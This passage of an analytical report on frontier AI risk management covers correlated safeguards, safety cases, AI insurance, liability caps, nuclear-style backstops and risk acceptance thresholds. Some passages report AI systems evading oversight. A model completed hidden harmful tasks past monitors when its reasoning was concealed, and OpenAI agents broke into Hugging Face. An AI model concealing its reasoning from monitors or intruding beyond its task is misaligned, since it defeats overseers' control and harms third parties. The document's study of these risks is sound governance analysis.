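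Whether safeguards fail independently or together can decide whether a model is within tolerance. The fictional coding agent has an inherent risk of 4% a year, and its limit, a share of the developer's total tolerance, is 0.2%. Two independent safeguards would leave a residual risk of 0.04%, well within the limit, while two that fail together would leave 0.4%, twice the limit.

Safeguards probably don't fail entirely independently, because a developer may train several of them on similar examples or use one definition of harm for all of them. Attackers also search for methods that get past all the safeguards at once, so the attacks that matter most are the least likely to be a random sample.

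Several safeguards can also depend on the same information. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a hidden harmful task, monitors that could read the model's reasoning almost always caught it. When testers hid the reasoning, the model succeeded 49% of the time on one test. Any other safeguard that relies on readable reasoning would presumably weaken at the same time. OpenAI has a similar problem with Astra. It regards alignment as the main protection against unauthorised actions and monitoring as the second layer, and both would fail if the model acquired harmful aims and learned to conceal its reasoning.

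OpenAI tries to reduce this dependence by training Astra's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers, to "decorrelate" them. It also uses some classifiers that read patterns inside the model instead of its words, which may catch attacks that a text filter misses. Separate training is unlikely to remove the dependence entirely, because both safeguards could still fail to cover a danger that nobody at the company thought of.

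A developer can measure the dependence between two safeguards by running the attacks that beat the first through the second. If 100 of 1,000 attacks get past refusal training, the classifier's result on those 100 matters more than its result on a fresh 1,000. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both singly and together, because single tests locate a weakness and combined tests show how the safeguards perform in use. Until a developer has done the combined test, it would be prudent for the register to list the 10% that gets past refusal training.

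### Safety cases

A developer still has to show how failure rates, outside tests and assumptions about dependence support a conclusion about safety. Companies in many safety-critical industries do this in a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough.

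A safety case for the fictional coding agent might begin with the claim that the yearly chance of a $500 million attack is below 1% if only verified customers can use the agent's hacking tools. Four narrower claims would support it:

- The inherent risk is no more than 4%. The evidence is capability tests and the experts' estimates.
- The safeguards together stop at least 75% of attack campaigns. The evidence is combined tests by outsiders.
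- The safeguards are running wherever customers can reach the agent. The evidence is an audit of every interface.
- The company would notice if any of this changed. The evidence is drills in which staff switch off a safeguard without warning.

Unlike a list of test results, the argument lets a critic see which claim a new finding affects. For example, the range of 1% to 15% for the fictional inherent risk undermines the first claim, however good the other evidence is. A company could start from the conclusion it wants and collect evidence to fit, so somebody should have the job of looking for flaws in the argument.

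OpenAI has something similar in its internal Safeguards Report on Astra, which informed the leadership's decision to release the model. The public version leaves out details that might help attackers. That is a sound reason to withhold them, but only people with access to the full report can check the whole argument.

A safety case for continuing to train a model is harder to make than one for releasing it, because nobody can yet test the abilities that further training will produce. The developer has to rely more on containment, frequent tests during the run and a commitment to stop if the tests go badly. The new security requirements that OpenAI put in place before restarting its largest training run in August are the kind of evidence such a case would contain. OpenAI later proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, which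 would in effect require a safety case at each one. Developers would have to write each case before reaching the threshold, while they could still change the training plan.

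## Can a developer transfer its risks to insurers, customers or the state?

A developer can pay an insurer to bear part of a loss, write contracts that leave the loss with customers, or ask the state to cover the largest losses. None of these by itself makes an accident less likely. In the bakery example, insurance would have cut the bakery's exposure by four-fifths but left people with allergies in just as much danger.

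With its safeguards working, the fictional coding agent has a 0.8% chance a year of enabling an attack that costs the victims $500 million. If courts would make the developer pay for all of it, the developer's expected loss is $4 million a year. Buying $50 million of cover lowers this to $3.6 million plus the premium, but the chance of an attack is still 0.8%. A register entry for a transferred risk therefore needs two residual risk levels, one for the company and one for everybody else. It should also give the policy's limit, exclusions and expiry date.

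### How an insurer can change a developer's conduct

Transferring risk to an insurer reduces harm only if the insurer's price or conditions lead the developer to act more safely. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that insurers have reasons to want this, because lower risks let them charge lower premiums and win customers, and because once they have sold a policy they gain from every loss they help prevent.

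An insurer begins by assessing the customer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS, describes several approaches. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI. Munich Re agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the model misses it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, requires certification against its own standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter.

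The insurer then sets a premium. Suppose the coding agent's safeguards have weakened, raising the yearly chance of an attack from 0.8% to 1.2%, and that restoring them would cost $1 million a year. Whether the developer gains from restoring them depends on its insurance.

| Cover | What the developer saves each year by restoring the safeguards |
|---|---|
| None | $2 million in expected losses |
| Full, with a fixed premium | Nothing |
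| Full, with a premium that follows the risk | $2 million in premiums |
| $50 million, with a premium that follows the risk | $0.2 million in premiums and $1.8 million in expected losses |

With full cover at a fixed premium, the developer has no financial reason to make the repair. Economists call this moral hazard. With only $50 million of cover, nine-tenths of the incentive still comes from the developer's own liability, so the insurer's pricing makes little difference.

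An insurer can influence a developer more through its conditions than through its price, because it can refuse to sell any cover until a safeguard is in place. A developer may accept such a condition even for a small policy. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, large AI companies buy specialist policies partly to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk.

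The insurer can also exclude losses that it does not want to cover, which leaves the developer with the full cost of those losses and no advice about how to prevent them. The threat of losing cover might also discourage executives from having safety issues written in the risk register. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers might sometimes use a safety issue reported inside a company to deny cover to its directors and officers.

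Supporters of private regulation by insurers point to older technologies. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts how insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products and set up an institute in 1959 that rated cars for crash safety. It credits the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Federal safety rules followed within a decade, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurers. Rune Kvist, who co-wrote the article, co-founded AIUC and would benefit if developers bought more insurance.

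Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. An article on the OECD's AI site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, praises cyber insurers for sending applicants long questionnaires and charging less for good safeguards. But Schwarcz and Wolff, whose 2025 study Allen summarises, conclude that cyber insurers largely failed as regulators. They competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff's account seems more convincing, because a questionnaire records only what a customer reports about its safeguards. An insurer of frontier models would need to test the safeguards itself or rely on someone who had.

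### What insurers will cover in 2026

Most companies that use AI have never bought AI insurance. They rely on "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither include nor exclude losses caused by AI. The broker Aon says more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, Hindustan Times reports. Insurers never priced that risk, and many are now preparing to exclude it.

The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many American insurers use. (It is unrelated to the ISO that publishes risk standards.) In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which cover a business for harms such as injuring people, damaging their property or defaming them. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of the exclusions.

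| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | General liability cover |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | General liability cover |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Separate cover for products and completed work |

In the hospital example, CG 40 47 would exclude the patients' injuries from the developer's general liability policy if they arose out of generative AI, but CG 40 48 would not. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Allen quotes one from W.R. Berkley that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint.

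Allen counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 filed exclusions for generative AI across 49 states by mid-2026, or about 48 per state. The figures are compatible because insurers file separately in each state and can file several forms. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests.

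A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but how many insurers will do so is unknown. AIG says it has no current plans to use one and adopts the standard forms automatically. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects the filings to lead to real exclusions soon, but thinks the extent will become clear only as companies renew their policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if insurers exclude it. Marsh negotiates for buyers, so this is partly a bargaining position, but it could still influence insurers that want its business.

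Specialist AI policies fill only a small part of the gap. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. Allen reports the same limit for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla, another specialist. Some of this cover would do little against the severe risks in a developer's safety framework. For example, a policy that pays when a model misses its accuracy target may not pay when a criminal uses an accurate model to attack a hospital.

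Large developers want far more cover than insurers offer. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said they would buy billions of dollars of it but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's brokerage, says that insurers have too little capacity for every kind of risk from the AI boom, but that this is changing. Both men sell insurance and gain when customers believe it is scarce, but the little that is known about developers' own policies supports their claims. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though Semafor noted that sources disputed the amount.

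### What Anthropic told investors about its insurance

Anthropic, as a buyer of insurance, describes the same shortage in its S-1. The company warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause, as quoted by CBS News. It also warns that cover for some AI liabilities may be unavailable on reasonable terms "or at all", which would leave it with significant uninsured losses, as quoted by the National Law Review.

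The filing also discloses that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Authors and publishers had sued because Anthropic used pirated books to train its models. The company agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Ropes & Gray, 2025, *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement*). The settlement was five times the insurance cover OpenAI reportedly had, although it came from an ordinary commercial dispute in which nobody was injured.

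Anthropic could afford the settlement, which was about 1% of its cash and short-term investments. These totalled $131.7 billion on 30 June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But the company also owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel.

Developers have also considered funding their own insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in 2025 that OpenAI was considering this. One method is a captive, an insurance company that the developer owns and funds. A captive can set money aside in advance and buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) on the wider market. Unless it buys reinsurance, the loss stays within the corporate group, so the register should list the treatment as acceptance even if the developer holds an insurance policy.

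### Why the largest risks are hard to insure

Insurers normally estimate a risk from past losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the lack of such data as the main difficulty in insuring AI. A short record without a catastrophe proves little, because five years without one are compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 45%, by the calculation used earlier for tests without a failure. The evidence in a risk register is not much more precise. When the coding agent's inherent risk was uncertain, its residual risk ranged from 0.2% to 3%, so the expected cost of insuring a $500 million loss would be between $1 million and $15 million a year.

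Known AI losses also vary enormously. Allen lists an Air Canada chatbot error that cost 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's settlement. He attributes them all to systems that confidently produce false content, but the settlement was about pirated books and the deepfake worked as the fraudsters intended. Some of the variation therefore comes from mixing different kinds of claim. An insurer that priced copyright, fraud and chatbot errors separately would have a better chance of estimating a typical loss for each, although it would have even fewer examples to use.

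More data would not solve the problem of many losses arriving at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will get more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so $200 million is nearly always enough. Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model and a single defect affects them together. The average is still $100 million a year, but in a typical century the insurer would have 99 years with no claims and one year with $10 billion of claims.

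Insurers can reduce the danger of many hurricane claims at once by selling policies in both Ohio and Florida. FDD (2025), a think tank's report on cyber insurance, notes that the same cyberattack can hit customers of different sizes in different places and industries. AI risks are also hard to diversify, because thousands of unrelated businesses now use the same few frontier models. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Reinsurance helps only if the reinsurer's other risks are different. Investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay them interest but cost them their capital if a specified disaster occurs. They too would need to estimate how likely the disaster is.

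Insurers define AI differently. Bloomberg Law compares one policy form that defines it as a system using "human-defined objectives" with another that covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". If an agent broke into a company without being asked to, an insurer using the first definition might argue that no human had defined that objective. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, so a developer that replaces its models every few months could find that a policy it bought earlier in the year does not cover its newest model, which it knows least about. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, and Anthropic admits in its S-1 that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

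Abraham and Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, doubt that these obstacles will last. Allen reports their prediction that worries about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber risk, though that market took about 20 years to mature. Such a market seems plausible for chatbot errors and other frequent, moderate losses. It is less plausible for a catastrophe, since insurers would need much more capital as well as better data.

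### Moving risk by contract

A developer's contracts can move risk to other parties or to the developer itself. An indemnity, which is a promise to pay for another party's losses, moves risk to the developer. According to Allen, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect business customers against certain intellectual property claims. Sellers reports that some of the indemnities in Anthropic's S-1 have no cap. Like a well-priced insurance policy, an indemnity can improve conduct. The developer chooses the training data, so if it has to pay when customers face copyright claims, it has a good reason to keep pirated books out.

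Liability caps move most other risks to the customer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and Allen reports that other developers offer comparable terms. A firm that paid $200,000 for an agent and lost $30 million through the agent's mistakes could recover less than 1% of its loss. The intellectual property indemnity does not cover bodily injury, discrimination or cyberattacks, and the cap still applies to those.

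A reasonable argument for such caps is that the customer decides which systems an agent can reach, and a developer with millions of users cannot price every use. But the customer cannot retrain the model, and a developer that bears almost none of the loss has less reason to fix faults that only it can fix. Allen adds that even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few frontier developers to choose from. Smaller customers may be unable to absorb the loss, in which case it falls on the victims.

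Caps might also fail to protect the developer. Anthropic told investors that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It is not settled whether an agent's actions legally count as a product, a service or something else. If a court refused to apply a cap, the whole loss would return to the developer, so the risk owner should record the cap as uncertain protection.

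Usage terms transfer risk by making customers responsible for what they do with a model. If the terms forbid hacking, a developer can close a hacker's account and argue that the hacker alone is to blame. The terms are useful against an established company that has something to lose, but a criminal group using a stolen credit card is unlikely to compensate anybody.

None of these contracts binds outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the two companies had no contract. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. According to Allen, OpenAI had not agreed as of early September. The hospital patients would be in a similar position, but with less money for lawyers, and they probably would not know which model the attackers had used.

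Open-weight release transfers control of the model to its users but does not by itself transfer the developer's losses. The developer may find it easier to argue that later harm was the user's fault, so its expected loss could fall even as the danger to the public rises. Insurers might find it easier to inspect a company that runs an open model on its own machines than one that rents a closed model. Allen observes that specialist policies are easier to write when the customer controls both the model and its use. That could help insure responsible businesses, but the people most likely to cause a catastrophe with open weights will not apply for insurance.

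### Nuclear power and the state as insurer

Governments have sometimes taken on losses that private insurers would not. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 after insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power at any price that utilities could pay. Congress has since extended it to 2065. Allen describes three layers:

- The operator of the reactor carries the first part of the loss, up to a fixed amount.
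- All the operators share the next part through retrospective assessments, which they pay only after an accident.
- The federal government stands behind both.

Suppose an accident causes $6 billion of damage (the figures here are invented). The operator's layer pays the first $1 billion. In the second layer, the owners of 100 reactors share the remaining $5 billion, at $50 million per reactor. The government pays nothing unless the damage exceeds the limit of the second layer. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their reactors.

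A report in July 2026 by AIUC, Aon and others, with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI, sketched a version for AI. As Allen summarises it, the private layer would be about $500 million and the industry's pool in the low tens of billions. The fictional $500 million attack would then cost the government nothing. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $4 billion after someone else's accident. Anthropic could pay that from its current cash, but a smaller developer might fail, leaving the others or the government to cover its share.

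Critics object that a backstop subsidises risk. The July report raises this objection to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which has the US government reinsure catastrophic terrorism losses, and cites evidence that the act has created moral hazard. Allen prefers the nuclear model because the industry's money is used up first. This reduces the subsidy but does not remove it. If there is a 0.1% chance per year of a loss that exceeds the industry's layers by $50 billion, free federal cover is worth $50 million a year to the industry. The government could charge that amount as a fee and vary it with each developer's safeguards, but it would face the same lack of data as a private insurer.

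The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, also on the nuclear model. Insurers would then have to examine each developer, and the developer could not operate without satisfying them. A law that required more cover than insurers sell would amount to a ban. If the law accepted captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, developers could meet the requirement without an outsider taking any of the risk. A requirement close to the amount that insurers can now provide would be workable and would bring in outside assessors, but the insurance would cover little of the losses from a catastrophe.

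Allen doubts that the nuclear model fits AI. The United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, while a defect in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. This objection is strong for faults that spread through customers' systems. It is weaker when a model escapes during training or thieves steal a developer's weights, because the accident then starts at a single company, and there are fewer frontier developers than reactors. A backstop or mandate could start with those accidents, since it would be easiest to establish who must pay for them.

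Allen's paper, which CSIS published in September 2026, makes four proposals that each build on an existing institution:

- NIST would run an anonymous database of AI incidents, and the law would require reports of severe ones. The model is an aviation scheme that gives pilots limited protection from enforcement when they report near misses.
- Federal and state officials would recommend limits on the new exclusions, and insurers would have to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
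- Congress would prepare a layered backstop, to follow once there was enough loss data to design it.
- Public authorities would license independent verification organisations, whose approval of an AI system would carry weight in court.

The incident database is the easiest to support, since even Schwarcz and Wolff, who are sceptical of insurers as regulators, want standardised incident data. Allen argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws because a report of a chatbot's mistake gives attackers nothing useful. But a detailed report of a jailbreak or sandbox escape could help someone repeat it, so the database would need to restrict access to reports of the incidents that matter most for catastrophic risk.

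Allen also claims that if the optimists about insurability are right, the backstop would never trigger and so would cost nothing. But developers and their investors might take more risk because they expect the government to pay for the worst outcomes, and the public would bear that extra risk even in years when the government paid nothing.

Fathom, a non-profit that supports the fourth proposal, developed the idea of independent verification organisations and funded Allen's paper. Gabriel Weil, a critic of the idea, warns that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the verifiers would need a public licence, that state bills forbid their staff to hold shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on their work would still have its own money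 at stake. The last safeguard is weak at present because an insurer with a $50 million limit has little to lose compared with the damage a frontier model could do.

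## Who may accept the risk that remains, and by what standard?

Once a developer has avoided, reduced or insured what it can, it accepts the rest, whether or not anybody decides to. In the fictional coding agent's entry, new tests showed that the safeguards stopped only 70% of attack campaigns, which raised the residual risk to 1.2% a year, above the 1% tolerance. Suppose the security team needs six weeks to add better checks, and the company keeps selling the agent in the meantime. The company has then accepted the 1.2% risk by default, even though the entry is still marked "open" and nobody has signed anything.

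To accept the risk knowingly, someone would have to write a short note like this one (also fictional).

| Field | Acceptance note |
|---|---|
| Risk accepted | 1.2% a year (range 0.3% to 4.5%) of an attack that costs victims more than $500 million |
| Accepted by | The chief executive, because the level is above tolerance |
| Reason | Customers use the agent to repair security flaws, and better checks are six weeks away |
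| Limit | If the safeguards stop fewer than 65% of campaigns, withdraw the agent's more powerful tools |
| Expiry | 15 May. The tools are withdrawn on that date unless the chief executive signs again |
| Who bears the harm | The victims of an attack and people who depend on them. Nobody has asked them |

Quinn and colleagues allow acceptance only for risks within tolerance, so this note is strictly speaking an exception, and someone more senior than the risk owner should sign it. The expiry date limits the added risk. Over six weeks, a risk of 1.2% a year comes to about 0.14%, compared with 0.09% at the earlier level of 0.8% a year. If the exception stays in place for a full year, the extra risk grows to 0.4 percentage points.

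Developers' published procedures are less specific about who accepts a risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The public standard for that decision is that risks be "sufficiently minimized", without the kind of numerical threshold that older industries have had to choose.

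### Limits in other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits that regulators use in other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly this limit would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

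British safety regulation uses two limits with a band between them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, wrote about this approach for nuclear power stations in 1992. Koessler and colleagues report the nuclear regulator's current figures for the risk of death to a member of the public:

| Risk per plant per year | What it means |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
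| Between the two | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The rule for the middle band is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which goes back to a British law of 1974. An operator has done enough when the cost of any further safety measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a measure costs $3 million and would halve the coding agent's 0.8% risk of a $500 million attack, which saves $2 million a year in expected losses. The measure fails a cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company should probably adopt it, because $3 million is not grossly disproportionate to $2 million. Critics say the principle is vague and can discourage innovation, and it is unclear at what ratio a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

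Regulators agree fairly well on the acceptable risk to one individual, and many, including the HSE, use one in a million a year. They disagree widely about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly chance is one in a million under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but one in 100 billion under a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations.

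Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 10⁻⁵/*N*² a year for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, so the permitted chance falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. An accident that kills 10 people may have a chance of at most one in 100,000 a year, and one that kills 100 people may have a chance of at most one in 10 million.

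If the fictional attack on hospitals killed 100 people, the Dutch limit would be one in 10 million per year, and a 1% yearly tolerance would be 100,000 times higher. The comparison is partly unfair because the Dutch formula was written for nuclear plants, whose benefits and dangers differ from those of an AI model. But even if the limit applied, a developer could not show that it had met it. By the rule used earlier, that would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

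AI developers also can't simply copy a risk limit from another industry. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries, and that few had systematically compared harms with benefits. Maritime regulators did, but they measured benefits by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than the developer earns from it.

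### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The agreement allowed them to define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or by other factors, and developers have mostly chosen capability. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, describes attacks that a model can carry out. The chance that anyone suffers such an attack also depends on how many criminals want to attempt one, whether they can access the model and how well the targets are defended.

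Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. The developer first states how much risk is too much. It then models the steps from a capability to the harm, works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards, and makes that level the capability threshold. From then on, it can rely mostly on capability tests, which are more dependable than risk estimates. If the developer hasn't set a risk limit, nobody knows whether the capability threshold keeps the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was, which can also make a threshold too strict.

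A risk threshold also lets a company compare different dangers, which it could not do using only descriptions of model capabilities. Suppose its cyber threshold corresponds to a 2% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people, and its biological threshold to a 0.1% chance of the same number of deaths. The company is tolerating 20 times as much cyber risk as biological risk, and should probably move some safety staff from biological to cyber work.

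A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for managers to decide afterwards that whatever risk they face is acceptable, but it gives them a new reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different person assess each stage of a biological attack, from idea to release, so that no one person can steer the final figure.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that risk estimates are very unreliable. There are few past incidents to draw on, and the relevant knowledge is divided between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore want a risk threshold to inform decisions without determining them. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto.

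*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by MIRI, a research institute that is pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that any list of warning signs will be incomplete because a very capable system could behave in ways nobody can anticipate. This objection applies to capability thresholds as well as risk estimates, because both start from dangers someone has thought of. It is a good reason to distrust a low risk estimate, although a developer without thresholds would know even less about its risks.

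The field has not closed these gaps since 2024. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking capabilities to it. Three months later, Ziosi and colleagues listed acceptance criteria meaningfully tied to harm as an open problem. They also find that companies apply their capability thresholds differently. Crossing one of Meta's thresholds leads to outcomes such as "do not release", while crossing one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's triggers particular safeguards. The remedies also vary. Some frameworks provide for deleting a model's weights and others only for pausing development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

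Ziosi and colleagues also find no settled way to accept or reject a model as a whole. If a model's cyber risk is acceptable but its biological risk is not, it is unclear whether the company should reject it. Some industries let an operator offset a higher risk in one place with an equal reduction elsewhere. A developer that did this might offset the biological risk with better protection from hacking, but the people protected would not necessarily be those exposed to a pathogen. Harms such as discrimination fit these methods worst, because they may not show up in capability tests and are hard to combine with harms measured in deaths or dollars.

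### The European Union's acceptance rules

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes risk acceptance a formal step. A developer that signs it commits to specifying its acceptance criteria for systemic risks (roughly, the large-scale risks of the most capable models) and to determining whether its model meets them. The result governs whether the developer continues to develop the model, sells it or uses it. Anderljung and Ziosi, who wrote some of the research, also helped write the Code as vice-chairs of its working groups.

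The criteria rely on risk tiers, which *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines as categories of expected harm for which a company decides in advance what safeguards and other responses it will apply. In the full assessment before a model goes on the market, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the developer compares each risk with its tiers, works out how far the safeguards lower the risk, and applies a safety margin for uncertainty.

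A safety margin can change whether a risk is acceptable. The best estimate of the coding agent's residual risk, 0.8%, is within the 1% tolerance, but its inherent risk could be anywhere between 1% and 15%. With a margin that covers that whole range, the safeguards would have to stop about 93% of attack campaigns (15% × 0.07 is about 1%), instead of the 75% that was enough without one. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave safety margins out when they apply their thresholds.

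If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should add safeguards and assess the model again. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a loop that ends when the risk is acceptable or the developer halts deployment. A developer that has already released the model may have to recall it. The Code also requires the developer to give its reasons for going ahead in a report on the model, which would cover the "reason" field of an acceptance note.

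The weakness of these rules is that the developer sets the criteria. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A company that set a lenient risk limit and documented it well could follow every step of the Code and still expose the public to high risk. METR (2025) published a template that companies can adapt to meet such legal requirements, but warned that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

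OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates what a developer might choose in response to the Code. Published in May 2026, it explains how OpenAI's practices fit the Code and a Californian law, and it has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines a systemic risk as one where a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This definition quantifies severity, which most frameworks do not. A full risk threshold would also limit how likely such an incident may be.

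### Judging a model against its rivals

Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk, the amount a model adds to a baseline, is usually the right measure for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, as long as developers express the increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

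The choice of baseline is more contentious. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the framework versions the paper examined.

| Developer | How rivals' models can matter |
|---|---|
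| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. It would then press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may change security levels if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
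| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It counts the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It counts the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Taken literally, Meta's wording has the odd consequence that if two companies have equally dangerous models on the market, neither model is critical, because the attack could happen without that one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

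Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that if a rival had already created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it. OpenAI argued that a rival's unprotected model would limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk. To use its clause, OpenAI would have to confirm the situation rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

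Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could make this judgement reliably. It would need to know what the rival's model can do and how good its safeguards are. But companies struggle to measure either even for their own models, and they keep some safeguards secret. Even if the company had perfect information, the total risk from misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the weaker model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both.

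Accident risks add up more directly. Suppose five developers each have a 0.2% chance a year of causing a serious accident, or about 1% in total. One of them cuts its safeguards and its risk rises to 1%, which brings the total to about 1.8%. The other four then relax their safeguards until each has a risk of 0.9%. Each of the four can truthfully say that it is safer than the first, but the total is now about 4.6%.

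Risk creep can also produce a large total risk. If each new model is allowed to add a tenth to the existing risk, ten models can multiply it by 2.6. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently state which they use. An assessment of the tenth model would show the whole increase against a fixed 2023 baseline, but only the increase since the ninth model if the baseline moves after each release.

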